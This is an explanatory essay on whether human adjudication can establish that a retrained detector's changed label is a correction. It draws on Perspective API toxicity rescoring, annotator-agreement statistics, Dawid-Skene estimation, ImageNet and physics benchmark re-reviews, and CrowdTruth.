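# Can human adjudication show that a changed concept label is a correction?

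## What it means to call a changed label a correction

A concept detector is a model trained to label whether an item, such as an online comment or a photograph of a retina, falls under a concept, such as "toxic" or "diseased". Engineers retrain detectors to remove known faults or to keep up with new material, and each retraining changes the labels of some items. Each such change is called a relabel. Engineers usually want to call it a correction, and the usual way to check is to show people the item and ask whether the old or the new label is right. How much their answer proves depends on what made the old label right or wrong, and the people who build and study labelled data disagree about that.

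### A test set scored twice

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts* to measure how readily language models produce offensive text. They sampled 100,000 sentences from a large collection of English web pages, cut each sentence in two, and kept the first halves as prompts for a model to continue. There was far too much text for people to label, so they used Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. They labeled the 21,744 prompts that scored above 0.5 as toxic.

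Those scores date from before September 2020. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same prompts with Perspective in February 2023, using the same threshold. Perspective labelled 11,676 of them toxic, 46 percent fewer than before (the paper's text gives 49 percent, but its counts work out to 46). About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

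Some of the changes look like clear corrections. The toxicity label for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the label for a prompt about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Others are harder to interpret. The label for "They have made assloads of animated shorts" rose from 0.14 to 0.60, which is odd if toxicity means more than the presence of a vulgar word.

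Jigsaw's published definition has two parts. A toxic comment is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable", and it is also "likely to make you leave a discussion". The people who labelled Perspective's training data worked from something looser. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, quote their instructions, which cover rude, disrespectful and unreasonable comments and then add "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". As Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out, the public definition joins its criteria with an "and" and the annotation scheme joins them with an "or". A crude joke between friends that drives nobody away is toxic under the instructions and not under the definition. ("Somewhat likely" is also a lower bar than "likely".)

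Most of what Jigsaw changed between the two scorings is unknown. Jigsaw told users that it could not announce every model update and that scores might change without notice. Users could not pin a version, and Hartmann and colleagues found no changelog. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a new model that went live in December 2021, but that launch covered ten new languages and left the existing ones alone, so it does not explain the change in the English scores. There is also little time left to investigate, because the service stays active only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets of text, but none of the models that produced them.

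About 10,000 prompts have an old label, a new label and no explanation for the change. What would make any one of these changes a correction?

A new label isn't a correction just because it came later, or from a detector that its makers regard as better. There is some circumstantial evidence that the label changes were corrections. Early versions of Perspective gave high scores to harmless comments that contained words like "gay" or "black", and Rieder and Skop describe how Jigsaw tried to fix this by adding Wikipedia articles with those words to the training data as non-toxic examples. Pozzobon and colleagues found that prompts with words such as "black", "white" and "sex" were common among those that lost the toxic label. Retraining may have continued to remove a known fault, but the finding is equally consistent with a detector that now discounts those words everywhere, including in abusive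 sentences. Pozzobon and colleagues looked at word clouds and the largest score changes, but did not ask people which label was right.

### Four explanations of a relabel

Here, a concept is a standard for sorting items. People may fix it by a written definition, by examples, by how they use a word or by the purpose the label serves. Its extension is the set of items to which it truly applies. A detector's outputs and a person's opinions are both attempts to match that set, and either can be wrong. The original concept is the one in use when the first labels were made.

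Suppose that Jigsaw's published definition, with its "and", fixes the original concept of toxicity. Suppose also that the people now in charge of the labels have drifted into using "toxic" only for attacks on groups, such as religious or ethnic ones. This shift is hypothetical but plausible, since Hartmann and colleagues find that researchers often conflate toxicity and hate speech. Now consider four invented comments that the old detector labelled toxic and the retrained one labels non-toxic.

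| Comment | Original concept | Present concept | What the relabel is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My gay brother gets married in June and we can't wait." | non-toxic | non-toxic | correction |
| "Funny how the break-ins started when your people moved here." | toxic | toxic | new error |
| "You write like a drunk toddler. Give up." | toxic | non-toxic | drift |
| "Well, that's certainly one way to raise a child." | no verdict | non-toxic | undetermined case |

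A correction replaces a label that was wrong under the original concept with one that is right under it. The remark about break-ins is an insult by either standard, so the relabel introduces an error. The new detector may let the remark through because it contains no rude word. The toddler comment is rude and could easily make its target leave. Its new label is right only because the standard has changed, which is what drift means here. The last comment is sarcastic, and the definition does not specify how likely a departure must be or whose departure counts. Whether such a comment has no correct label under the original concept, or one that is hard to find, is a separate dispute.

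Careful people who hold the present concept will back the new label for three of these four comments, but only one of the three changes is a correction. Their verdicts are useful for catching the new error, but they don't distinguish the correction from the drift and the undetermined case.

Nobody knows how common each kind is among the 10,000 prompts. Undetermined cases could be numerous. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that participants disagreed in some way on 85 percent of the comments. But disagreement doesn't prove that a case is undetermined, because two people can differ over a comment when one of them has misread it.

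The definition of toxicity refers to what readers will do, which creates a complication that "diseased retina" mostly avoids. A code word that meant nothing to most people in 2020 may drive them out of a discussion in 2023. The definition is the same but the comment's effect has changed, so the 2020 and 2023 labels may both have been true when the detector produced them. Hartmann and colleagues accept that new slurs and coded language gave Jigsaw good reason to retrain. The simplest way to keep the four explanations usable is to treat the comment, its date and its readership together as the item being labelled. A later label for 2023 readers then doesn't contradict an earlier label for 2020 readers, and one label can correct another only when both concern the same item.

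### Two questions inside one

Adjudication is a second judgment, by one person or a panel, meant to settle a disagreement between labels. In medicine the panel often consists of specialists; for online comments it may be a few more paid raters. Whether the new label is a correction depends on whether the adjudicators' verdict matches the concept they now hold and whether that concept is the original one.

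People can fail on the first count because they misread, get tired, miss sarcasm, or guess at what the employer wants to hear. Common remedies include giving them more time, adding a second reader, discussing the hard cases, and showing them the same item a week later to see whether they give the same answer.

None of those remedies addresses the second count. Suppose five adjudicators read the toddler comment twice, discuss it and vote unanimously that it is non-toxic, and would vote the same way next week. Their verdict accurately reflects their concept of toxicity. But they have come to reserve "toxic" for attacks on groups, and the comment is still toxic under the original definition. They would also vote unanimously on the comment about the gay brother's wedding, so the vote count can't distinguish the two cases.

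Adjudication can also fail when adjudicators hold exactly the original concept but apply it carelessly. If the answer to both questions is yes and the verdict favours the new label, the relabel is a correction. If either answer is no, the verdict may still be true, as it is for the wedding comment, where the old and new concepts agree, but it isn't the kind of evidence the engineers wanted.

RealToxicityPrompts reports one human check of Perspective's toxicity labels. Three of the paper's authors judged 100 web documents and agreed with the labels 88 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for text written by the language model GPT-2. This is decent evidence that the 2020 detector roughly matched what three researchers meant by "toxic" that year, with room for a fair number of mistakes. Suppose the same three people repeated the exercise on the 2023 scores and got 95 percent. The higher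 agreement could mean that the detector had improved, or that their own sense of the word had changed along with everyone else's, including that of the people who label Jigsaw's data.

Going back to Jigsaw's instructions doesn't fully solve the problem either. Hartmann and colleagues observe that toxicity benchmarks usually take their labels from the same annotation scheme that produced Perspective's training data. Agreement with such a benchmark shows that the detector follows the scheme, but not whether the scheme, with its "or", captures the concept that Jigsaw published.

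The same problem arises when people state an AI system's goals in fixed words, such as a rule against harm to any person, but a detector decides what counts as "harm" or "person". Retraining the detector leaves the rule's wording unchanged but may change how the system acts. A mild version of this has already happened with Perspective, which HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models, used to score toxicity. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same stored outputs in April 2023, one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

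### Annotators, gold labels and agreement

An annotator is a person who gives an item a label. The gold label is the single label that developers then treat as true when they train or test a model, and the name is generous. For Perspective's main toxicity model, Rieder and Skop report, at least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". They saw the comment without the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. Once that has happened, a comment that narrowly divided the workers can look the same as one on which they all agreed. (The researchers behind CrowdTruth, an annotation method, keep such divisions because they regard them as information about the item.)

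The gold labels in RealToxicityPrompts come from applying a threshold of 0.5 to the scores of a model trained on merged human ratings. The 2023 relabels therefore replaced one machine output with another.

When several annotators label the same items, researchers want to know how far they agree, and the raw percentage can mislead because people will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. In the form that *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022) gives, it is

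α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement that chance would produce. With two annotators and two possible labels, D_o is simply the share of items on which they differ. For D_e, put all the labels from both annotators into one pool and draw two at random; D_e is the probability that they differ. If the pool holds n labels, n₁ of them "toxic" and n₀ "non-toxic", then D_e = 2n₀n₁ / n(n − 1), the two-label formula that also appears in *RedactionBench* (2026). Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

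If two annotators label 100 comments and differ on 10, they agree 90 percent of the time and D_o is 0.10.

In the first case, the classes are balanced. The two annotators agree that 45 comments are toxic and 45 are non-toxic, and they disagree on the other 10. Together they give 100 labels of each kind. The expected disagreement, D_e, is about 0.50 and the observed disagreement is 0.10, so alpha is about 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80.

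If toxicity is rare, the two annotators might both call one comment toxic, both call 89 non-toxic, and again split on 10. The pool then has 12 "toxic" labels and 188 "non-toxic" ones, so D_e drops to about 0.113 and alpha is 0.12, even though the percentage agreement is still 90%.

Changing a single label can sharply alter alpha in a small sample. In a toy example from *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024), with six items and three labels for each, changing one label lowers alpha from 0.24 to −0.06, while percentage agreement stays at about 89%.

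Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes the dispute over kappa, a close relative of alpha. Gwet objects that the chance term treats every label as though the annotators had assigned it at random, which they plainly had not. Kraemer and colleagues accept the low values, arguing that reliable measurement is hard when nearly all the items are alike. Kraemer's view fits the invented example better. Of the 11 comments that at least one annotator called toxic, the two agreed on only one. That should worry anyone who wants to find toxic comments, and it isn't visible in the 90 percent figure. Still, an alpha of 0.12 alone could suggest that the annotators were close to guessing about everything, so it makes sense to report both numbers, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026)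 does for AI judges of safety.

This matters when comparing datasets. Toxic comments are fairly rare online, but Gehman and colleagues deliberately oversampled them by drawing equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the score range. The same annotators, labeling the same way, could reach an acceptable alpha on that material and a poor one on an ordinary comment section.

Alpha also compares annotators only with one another. Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, wrote new prescriptive criteria for offensive language, with particular attention to casual and non-mainstream usage, and produced two newly labelled datasets. Agreement between human and language-model annotators was higher than in the original datasets, whose annotators had followed descriptive instructions that left more to their own judgment. Tighter criteria can raise agreement by giving all annotators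 the same new concept, and agreement would rise just as much if that concept differed from the one the first annotators had applied.

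## The view that each item has one correct label

Agreement among annotators would be better evidence that a label is correct if each item had one correct label, as the traditional view of labelling holds. On this view, an item either falls under the concept or it doesn't, a label is a fallible measurement of that fact, and most disagreements between annotators come from mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, describe a high-confidence true label for each item as the ultimate goal of annotation.

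For many concepts, each item clearly has one correct label. A retina is diseased or healthy before any doctor looks at the photograph. A snake belongs to one species however its photo is captioned, and an integral has one value. The view also makes sense of the word "correction". Unanimous panels are sometimes wrong, which would be impossible if the right label were whatever most people say.

When annotators make mistakes independently, taking the majority label removes many of those mistakes. If each annotator is right 80 percent of the time, the majority of three is right about 90 percent of the time, and the majority of five about 94 percent.

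### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A majority vote counts everyone equally, although some annotators are better than others. Identifying the better ones to give them more weight seems to require the true answers, which are what the researcher is trying to find. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each annotator's error rates without the true answers. They were working with patient records, where several doctors take a history from the same patient and write down different things, and nobody has the true version.

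In their model, each item has a hidden true class. Each class k has a frequency π_k, its share of all items. Each annotator j has an error table, whose entry θ_j(k, l) is the probability that the annotator labels an item of true class k as l. With two labels, two numbers determine the table, such as how often the annotator calls a toxic comment toxic and how often they call a harmless one toxic.

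If a researcher knew all these numbers, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each class for item i:

P(class k | labels) ∝ π_k × θ_1(k, y_i1) × θ_2(k, y_i2) × …

where y_ij is the label that annotator j gave. Start with how common the class is, and multiply by how likely each annotator was to give the label they gave if that class were the true one. Do the same for every other class, then scale the results so that they add up to 1.

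Since nobody knows the numbers, the method estimates them and the true classes in turn. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of short videos with labels for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, used it in roughly this form:

1. Guess the true label of each item from the annotators' labels, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and work out the class frequencies and each annotator's error table.
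3. Use those figures to recompute the probability of each class for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

After the first round the guesses are probabilities rather than firm labels. If p_i(k) is the current probability that item i belongs to class k, and there are N items, the updates in step 2 (which also appear in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026)) are

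π_k = (1/N) Σ_i p_i(k)

θ_j(k, l) = Σ_{i: y_ij = l} p_i(k) / Σ_i p_i(k)

Suppose the probabilities of being toxic add up to 200 over all the comments, and to 150 over the comments that annotator j called toxic. Then j's estimated rate of catching toxic comments is 150/200, or 0.75.

This is a case of the EM (expectation–maximization) algorithm. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure", although according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody at the time understood when the procedure converges or when the labels determine a unique answer. Researchers later proved that the answer is unique for some versions of the model.

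An error table holds more information than a single accuracy score. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that an annotator who labels 90 percent of items toxic, whatever their true class, has no effect on the result, because the vote cancels out of the formula. An annotator who is reliably wrong is as informative as one who is reliably right.

There is good evidence that the method can work when each item has a factually correct label. *BayesPath* (2026) describes AI agents that read pathology slides, with one component voting on which organ the tissue came from. The researchers ran an adapted version of the 1979 procedure on the votes alone. They knew the actual organs, so they computed the true error table and compared it with the procedure's estimate. The procedure had found the main confusions, such as heart read as muscle and spleen read as esophagus.

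### A label can flip although no vote has changed

If three annotators, each 80 percent accurate on both classes, vote yes, yes and no on an item, the probability that the true answer is yes depends on how common positive items are.

| | Half of all items are positive | 5 percent are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Yes: frequency × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.0640 | 0.0064 |
| No: frequency × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.0160 | 0.0304 |
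| Probability of yes | 0.80 | 0.17 |

With two yes votes and one no, the no cancels one yes, and the remaining yes multiplies the odds that the item is positive by four. If fewer than one in five items are positive, no is still the more likely answer. If 5 percent are positive, three yes votes out of three raise the probability to only 0.77.

In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three annotators vote for a category that covers 20 percent of items. The model gives that category a probability of only 0.11, because the two who chose it tend to overuse it and the third annotator rarely misses it.

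The frequency matters for relabels because the procedure estimates it from the whole batch. Suppose a comment has two votes for "toxic" and one against, in a batch where half the comments are toxic. If the comment and its three votes are moved to a batch from an ordinary comment section, the estimated frequency of toxicity drops. The label may then change from toxic to non-toxic, even though no annotator has reconsidered their vote and nobody has learned anything new about the comment.

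That relabel is usually a correction if 5 percent is the right frequency for comments like this one. But by the model's figures, 17 of every 100 items with these votes are truly positive, so changing all of them to "no" corrects 83 labels and introduces 17 errors. The frequency can also be wrong for a particular item, for example when its batch contains only disputed cases and so has an unusual share of positives.

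### What more votes cannot settle

The model assumes that every item has a true class, and it returns one whatever the votes are about. For *DAiSEE*, the procedure produced a "ground truth" level of boredom for every clip, on a scale from very low to very high. There may be no fact about whether a person's boredom was high or very high, but the output looks the same whether or not there is one.

It also assumes that annotators do better than chance. In a yes-or-no task, swapping the two classes in any solution and rearranging the error tables to match produces a second solution that fits the votes exactly as well. The only reason to prefer one over the other is the belief that most people are right most of the time. Passonneau and Carpenter concede that the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies" when too many annotators are adversarial.

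An old label and one reviewer's verdict give only two votes per item, too few to estimate how often each annotator is wrong. On a yes-or-no task, two votes form four possible pairs, whose shares must add up to 1, so there are only three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: how often the correct label is yes, and two error rates for each annotator. With three annotators, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for using three observers because error rates can't be estimated from two fallible ones.

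*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies independence as the key assumption, meaning that, given the true class, one annotator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) adds the assumption that each annotator behaves the same way throughout. But real annotators share instructions, backgrounds and blind spots, so they can make the same mistakes. For example, the workers who rated Perspective's training comments all saw them without the surrounding conversation, so a joke that needs its context could mislead all of them. If half the items are positive and each annotator is 80 percent accurate, three independent yes votes make yes 98 percent probable. If the three annotators always err together, the probability is 80 percent, the same as with one vote.

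Some extensions of the model allow for difficult items, but this doesn't solve the problem. One of them, GLAD, estimates a difficulty for each item and an ability for each annotator. A comment comes out as difficult when annotators split on it, so one that everybody misreads in the same way comes out as easy because the vote is unanimous.

When annotators all change their concept in the same way, the change looks just like better judgment. Suppose that 20 percent of comments attack groups, 10 percent are personal insults like the earlier example, "You write like a drunk toddler", and the rest are harmless. The original concept of toxicity covers both attacks and insults. Three annotators have come to count only attacks on groups, and each applies that narrower concept correctly 90 percent of the time. The best fit to their votes is a toxicity rate of 20 percent and three annotators who are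 each 90 percent accurate. If all three vote no on the toddler comment, this fit puts its probability of being toxic below 0.1 percent.

Suppose instead that the original concept was always the narrow one and the old "toxic" label was a mistake. The annotators would cast the same votes and the model would give the same figures, even though the relabel would now be a correction rather than drift. Because the votes are the model's only input, a hundred more annotators with the same concept would only push the probability closer to zero.

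Bringing back the old annotators helps only if someone compares the two groups. If ten people from 2020 and thirty from 2023 are pooled, the hidden class will tend to match the 2023 group's labels, and the 2020 group's labels for personal insults will appear as errors in their tables.

### Four re-reviews of ImageNet

ImageNet-1k is a standard test of image recognition. Its validation set has 50,000 photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. The people who built it searched the web for images of each class and asked annotators whether that class was present. Several teams have since checked the labels for errors.

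Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, gathered candidate labels from a varied set of image models. The researchers kept the old label without review where all the models agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for human review. Five raters judged each candidate label, and the researchers combined the answers with Dawid and Skene's method, which matched labels from computer vision experts better than majority voting did. The original labelling of animals had drawn on expert websites, so for those images they counted the old label as a sixth vote, which sensibly treats it as fallible evidence.

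Only 90 percent of the original labels counted as correct under the new ones. Two models each scored slightly higher, at about 90.5 percent. When one of the best recent models disagreed with the original label and only one of the two could be right, the model was right under the new labels more often than not.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. For ImageNet, an algorithm flagged 5,440 suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each. They upheld the old label in 2,524 cases. In the other 2,916, fewer than three of the five supported it, but a majority backed the algorithm's alternative in only 1,428, about a quarter of all the flagged labels. In the remaining 1,488, they thought that both labels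 applied, or neither, or they reached no majority.

Northcutt and colleagues also found that some replacement labels were wrong even when all five workers had agreed on them. They describe such cases as rare, but counting votes can't reveal them. They found these errors by looking at the pictures again themselves.

A panel can put more work into each item than a crowd can. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by one strong model on 20,000 ImageNet images that an earlier team had checked for additional valid labels. Five panelists first judged the 221 predictions that no earlier panel had seen, then discussed every image on which they weren't unanimous. Sometimes one panelist had noticed evidence that the others had missed, and it changed the outcome. After the review, 378 of the 676 still counted as mistakes. In the other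 298, or 44 percent, the model was right, the answer was unclear or the original label was at fault.

To decide where a class ended, the panelists looked at ImageNet's own examples rather than the everyday meaning of the word. If examples define the concept, this is at least an attempt to apply the original one, but it doesn't always give an answer. The title refers to a photograph of an unbaked bagel that was labeled "dough" and that the model classified as "bagel".

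In the most thorough and most recent review, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues trained seven annotators and relabelled the whole validation set. They found about 12 percent of the original labels incorrect, including those on the 3.8 percent of images that show no object from any of the 1,000 classes. Some errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier".

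But the annotators also revised class names and definitions as they went, because they kept finding edge cases, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. A relabel that follows from a revised definition may be right only under the new definition, and the 12 percent figure doesn't separate those relabels from repairs of plain mistakes. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge a related risk that if the shared table defines a class wrongly, every image in that class inherits the error. Consistency checks won't find such an error, because everyone using the table shares it.

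They also recall an earlier case study of difficult images on which OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with their annotators. On a second look, the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own about half the time. It would be a mistake to trust either side automatically, but seeing the model's answer may also influence the annotators' second judgment.

### When an answer can be recalculated

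Physics benchmarks allow a firmer test because a reviewer can often work out the answer. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physics PhD students review 250 questions, from four benchmarks, on which the graders had rejected the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The review found that 143 of the rejections were due to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to a grader failing to recognise a correct answer, and 12 to errors by the model.

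In one problem about the apparent angles between stars, the reference answer was −√2. The problem asks for a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, neither of which can be negative, so the ratio can't be negative. The reference solution had the right formula but an error in the final arithmetic. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct, and no panel is needed to settle that.

Other cases did need judgment. Two reviewers looked at 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56 (29 percent), which then went to a third review. Most of these disagreements were about whether the benchmark or its grader was at fault, but in 22 of them, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not.

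A benchmark item can be faulty without the model's answer being a correction. One question asks how long an electron was in flight but gives no distance or timing data, so as written it is an undetermined case. Another asks whether a weakly damped particle can return to its equilibrium position faster than a critically damped one. The reference answer is no, and the model answered yes. The reviewer agreed with the model based on the wording, but suspected that the question's author had meant "without overshooting", which would make the reference answer right. Physics alone can't determine which answer is correct, because that depends on whether the question is defined by its wording or by its author's intention.

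For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from experts across theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The researchers wanted answers that were easy to verify and hard to guess, and they turned symbolic answers into numbers to make grading easier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got 49 of the 50 right.

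Astra's score was lower in the first round of marking because Chandra and colleagues thought it had made errors in several more problems. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Once the experts fixed these errors, Astra's answer proved correct in every case. A rule that always treated the expert's original answer as correct would have kept the errors in the answer key.

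This is stronger evidence than a vote of the same size, because two faulty calculations rarely produce the same long decimal, while two people who are wrong about a yes-or-no question always give the same answer. The experts' second look wasn't blind, since they knew there was a rival answer. But a third physicist who doubts the result can redo the calculation without relying on anyone's opinion.

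### Checks that do not rest on the judges' opinion

Calling a relabel a correction is safest when such a check exists. In medicine, the check may be a biopsy or what happens to the patient later. *Problems of Identification of Cases of Chronic Disease* describes a series of studies, beginning with one by Richard Cabot, that compared hospital doctors' diagnoses with autopsy findings. Most of the studies came from large teaching hospitals with good laboratories and available consultants, yet they generally found sizable discrepancies. A second doctor with the same training, looking at the same symptoms, might well have made the same mistakes.

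Because definitive tests can be risky or expensive, a senior clinician's opinion may be used instead. Walter and Irwig warn that treating that clinician as free of error biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. When the senior clinician is wrong and a junior is right, the disagreement is counted as the junior's error.

A pathologist also makes judgments, so independence is a matter of degree. The check's errors should have different causes from the judges' errors. Even for ImageNet, evidence beyond the judges' impressions of the object is occasionally available. Vasudevan and colleagues examined a photograph of a yellow car that their model had classified as a taxi. They recognised a bridge in the background, worked out the city, and found pictures of its taxis with the same car model and style of license plate. Volkov and colleagues traced a photograph labelled Saharan horned viper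 to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and changed the label to sidewinder, a species that non-experts can hardly distinguish from the viper.

An outside check can establish a fact about an item, but it settles the label only if people already agree on which fact the concept depends on. In the bagel case, the baker could tell the panel exactly when the dough was shaped and when it went into the oven, and the panel would still have to decide whether an unbaked bagel is a bagel.

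Toxicity falls somewhere in between. A platform could in principle measure how often readers leave a discussion after seeing a comment, which would test one half of Jigsaw's definition. The other half concerns rudeness, and it is hard to think of a check for that which doesn't ultimately rely on asking people.

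## The view that disagreement is information

When an item can only be labeled by asking people, someone has to decide how to interpret their disagreements. Dawid and Skene's method treats disagreements as mistakes about a hidden true label, while Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, treat them as information about the item. They call their theory crowd truth, and the annotation method built on it is called CrowdTruth.

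Most of their examples come from medical texts. An annotator reads a sentence with two highlighted terms and picks the relation it expresses between them, such as "treats", "causes" or "side effect". The 12 relations come from UMLS, a large medical vocabulary. The annotator can pick several, or answer "none" or "other".

One sentence reports that patients with severe kidney failure who receive gadolinium agents show signs of a disease called nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators chose "causes" and others chose "side effect". By definition, a cause always produces its effect, while a side effect is only something a drug may lead to. But Aroyo and Welty found that neither experts nor lay people could tell which of the two a sentence expressed. They conclude that the gadolinium sentence has no single true interpretation.

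### Seven myths about annotation

Aroyo and Welty list seven beliefs that they regard as myths, although they grant that each has some basis in fact.

| Myth | Their objection |
|---|---|
| One truth | Many sentences have more than one reasonable reading |
| Disagreement is bad | It can reveal a vague sentence, an unclear relation or a careless annotator |
| Detailed guidelines help | They raise agreement by forcing choices that annotators may not believe |
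| One annotator is enough | Some sentences have five or six popular readings, and one person can't supply them all |
| Experts are better | Experts' labels were not significantly better, and experts read in facts they already knew |
| All examples are created equal | A model that fails on a vague sentence should lose less credit than one that fails on a clear sentence |
| Once done, forever valid | Perspectives change, so old labels can go out of date |

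The objection to detailed guidelines also applies to adjudication. The guidelines for ACE 2002, an earlier annotation project, took more than a year to write and required annotators to assume that geographic relations are static. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos in the nation's capital counts as placing her in the capital, although on one clear reading she has left it. As with Hou's tighter criteria, annotators who agree under this rule do so because they are following it.

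Aroyo and Welty also make the much broader claim that, outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative" and has most to do with agreement and consensus. If this were literally true, the unanimous mistakes that Northcutt and colleagues found could not count as mistakes. The gadolinium sentence supports the more modest claim that some questions have no single answer among the available labels, and CrowdTruth's method requires only that claim.

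### Turning votes into scores

Disagreement can come from the item, the label set or the annotator. In the medical task, these are the sentence, the list of relations and the worker. A single disagreement doesn't show which one caused it, so CrowdTruth gives each sentence to many workers and each worker many sentences. If workers who usually agree with others disagree about one sentence, the sentence is probably unclear. If one worker disagrees with everyone else about nearly every sentence, the worker is probably careless.

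The calculation has three steps:

1. Turn each worker's choices on a sentence into a vector of 14 numbers, one for each relation plus "none" and "other", with 1 for a chosen option and 0 for the rest.
2. Add up the vectors of all the workers who read the sentence.
3. For each relation, compute the cosine of the angle between this total and a vector that has a 1 for that relation and 0 everywhere else.

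If n_r workers chose relation r, the cosine comes to

score(r) = n_r / √(n_1² + n_2² + … + n_14²)

A score of 1 means nobody chose anything else. The sentence's clarity is its highest score. Two sentences from the published data show the range of scores.

| | Sentence 738 | Sentence 745 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | is a 8, causes 2, manifestation 1, side effect 1, part of 1 | causes 5, side effect 4, manifestation 3, symptom 2, associated with 1 |
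| Sum of squares | 71 | 55 |
| Highest score | 8 / √71 = 0.95 | 5 / √55 = 0.67 |

A rule that picks the most popular relation would label the first sentence "is a" and the second "causes", and treat both labels as equally certain. Under CrowdTruth, the second sentence gets less weight in training and testing. "Side effect" scores 0.54 on that sentence, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would be labeled both "causes" and "side effect".

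The score doesn't behave like a probability, although Aroyo and Welty view it as the probability that the sentence expresses the relation. If half the workers choose one relation and half choose another, each relation scores 0.71. A relation's score also depends on how the other votes are divided. Suppose 5 of 15 workers choose "causes" and the other 10 all choose "side effect". "Causes" then scores 5 / √125, or 0.45. If those 10 workers divide evenly between "side effect" and "symptom" instead, it scores 5 / √75, or 0.58. With a threshold of 0.5, the label "causes" changes from no to yes, although only the same five workers chose it.

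The method also uses cosines to assess workers. On sentence 738, a worker who chose only "is a" has a cosine of 0.94 with the other workers' combined votes, and a worker who chose only "side effect" has a cosine of 0. One zero means little, so the method averages over all the sentences a worker has read, excluding the least clear ones. It marks workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. Aroyo and Welty report that these measures are more than 90 percent effective at identifying low-quality workers.

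The method computes how often workers who choose one relation also choose another, which shows where two labels overlap. It also takes each relation's highest score on any sentence, to see whether any sentence expresses it clearly. UMLS defines "manifestation" precisely, but Aroyo and Welty couldn't find examples of it in medical texts. When a retrained detector changes a sentence's label from "causes" to "side effect", the reason may be that the labels overlap rather than a mistake about the sentence.

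### Is the disagreement repeatable?

Disagreement is informative only if other annotators would disagree in much the same way. In one experiment, Aroyo and Welty gave each of 30 sentences to 10, 20 and 30 workers. The overall pattern of choices was the same with 20 workers as with 30, but different with 10. Across several experiments, 15 to 20 workers per sentence gave the same pattern as any larger number up to 50.

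Stronger evidence comes from repeating whole tasks. Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, analysed a task in which workers watched short news videos and chose the relevant concepts from a list. Researchers ran it three times, at least three months apart. Agreement between workers was low in every round, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.25 and 0.44 across five versions of the task. Yet the share of workers who chose each concept correlated at 0.85 or more between any two rounds. Workers tended to split over the same concepts each time, which wouldn't happen if they disagreed mostly through carelessness. There were only ten videos, and workers could take part in more than one round, so part of the stability may come from the same people giving the same answers.

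The number of annotators needed for a stable agreement score varies with the task. Inel and colleagues estimate 6 to 14 workers per item for the videos, but about 90 for sorting complaints about clothes into problems of size and fit. An adjudication panel of five would give little information about how opinion divides on either kind of item.

### How good are the labels?

Aroyo and Welty compared the crowd with medical experts, who agreed with one another on only 30 percent of the sentences. The crowd's most popular choice covered 95 percent of what the experts agreed on. This is good evidence that the crowd can handle the clear cases, but the comparison can't show how well it handles the other 70 percent, where there was no expert consensus to match.

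The experts also made a characteristic mistake. One sentence credits a physician with identifying the relationship between hemophilia and hemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. The sentence mentions only a relationship, but the medical experts marked it as expressing "causes" because they knew that hemophilia causes the joint disease, while the crowd read it more literally.

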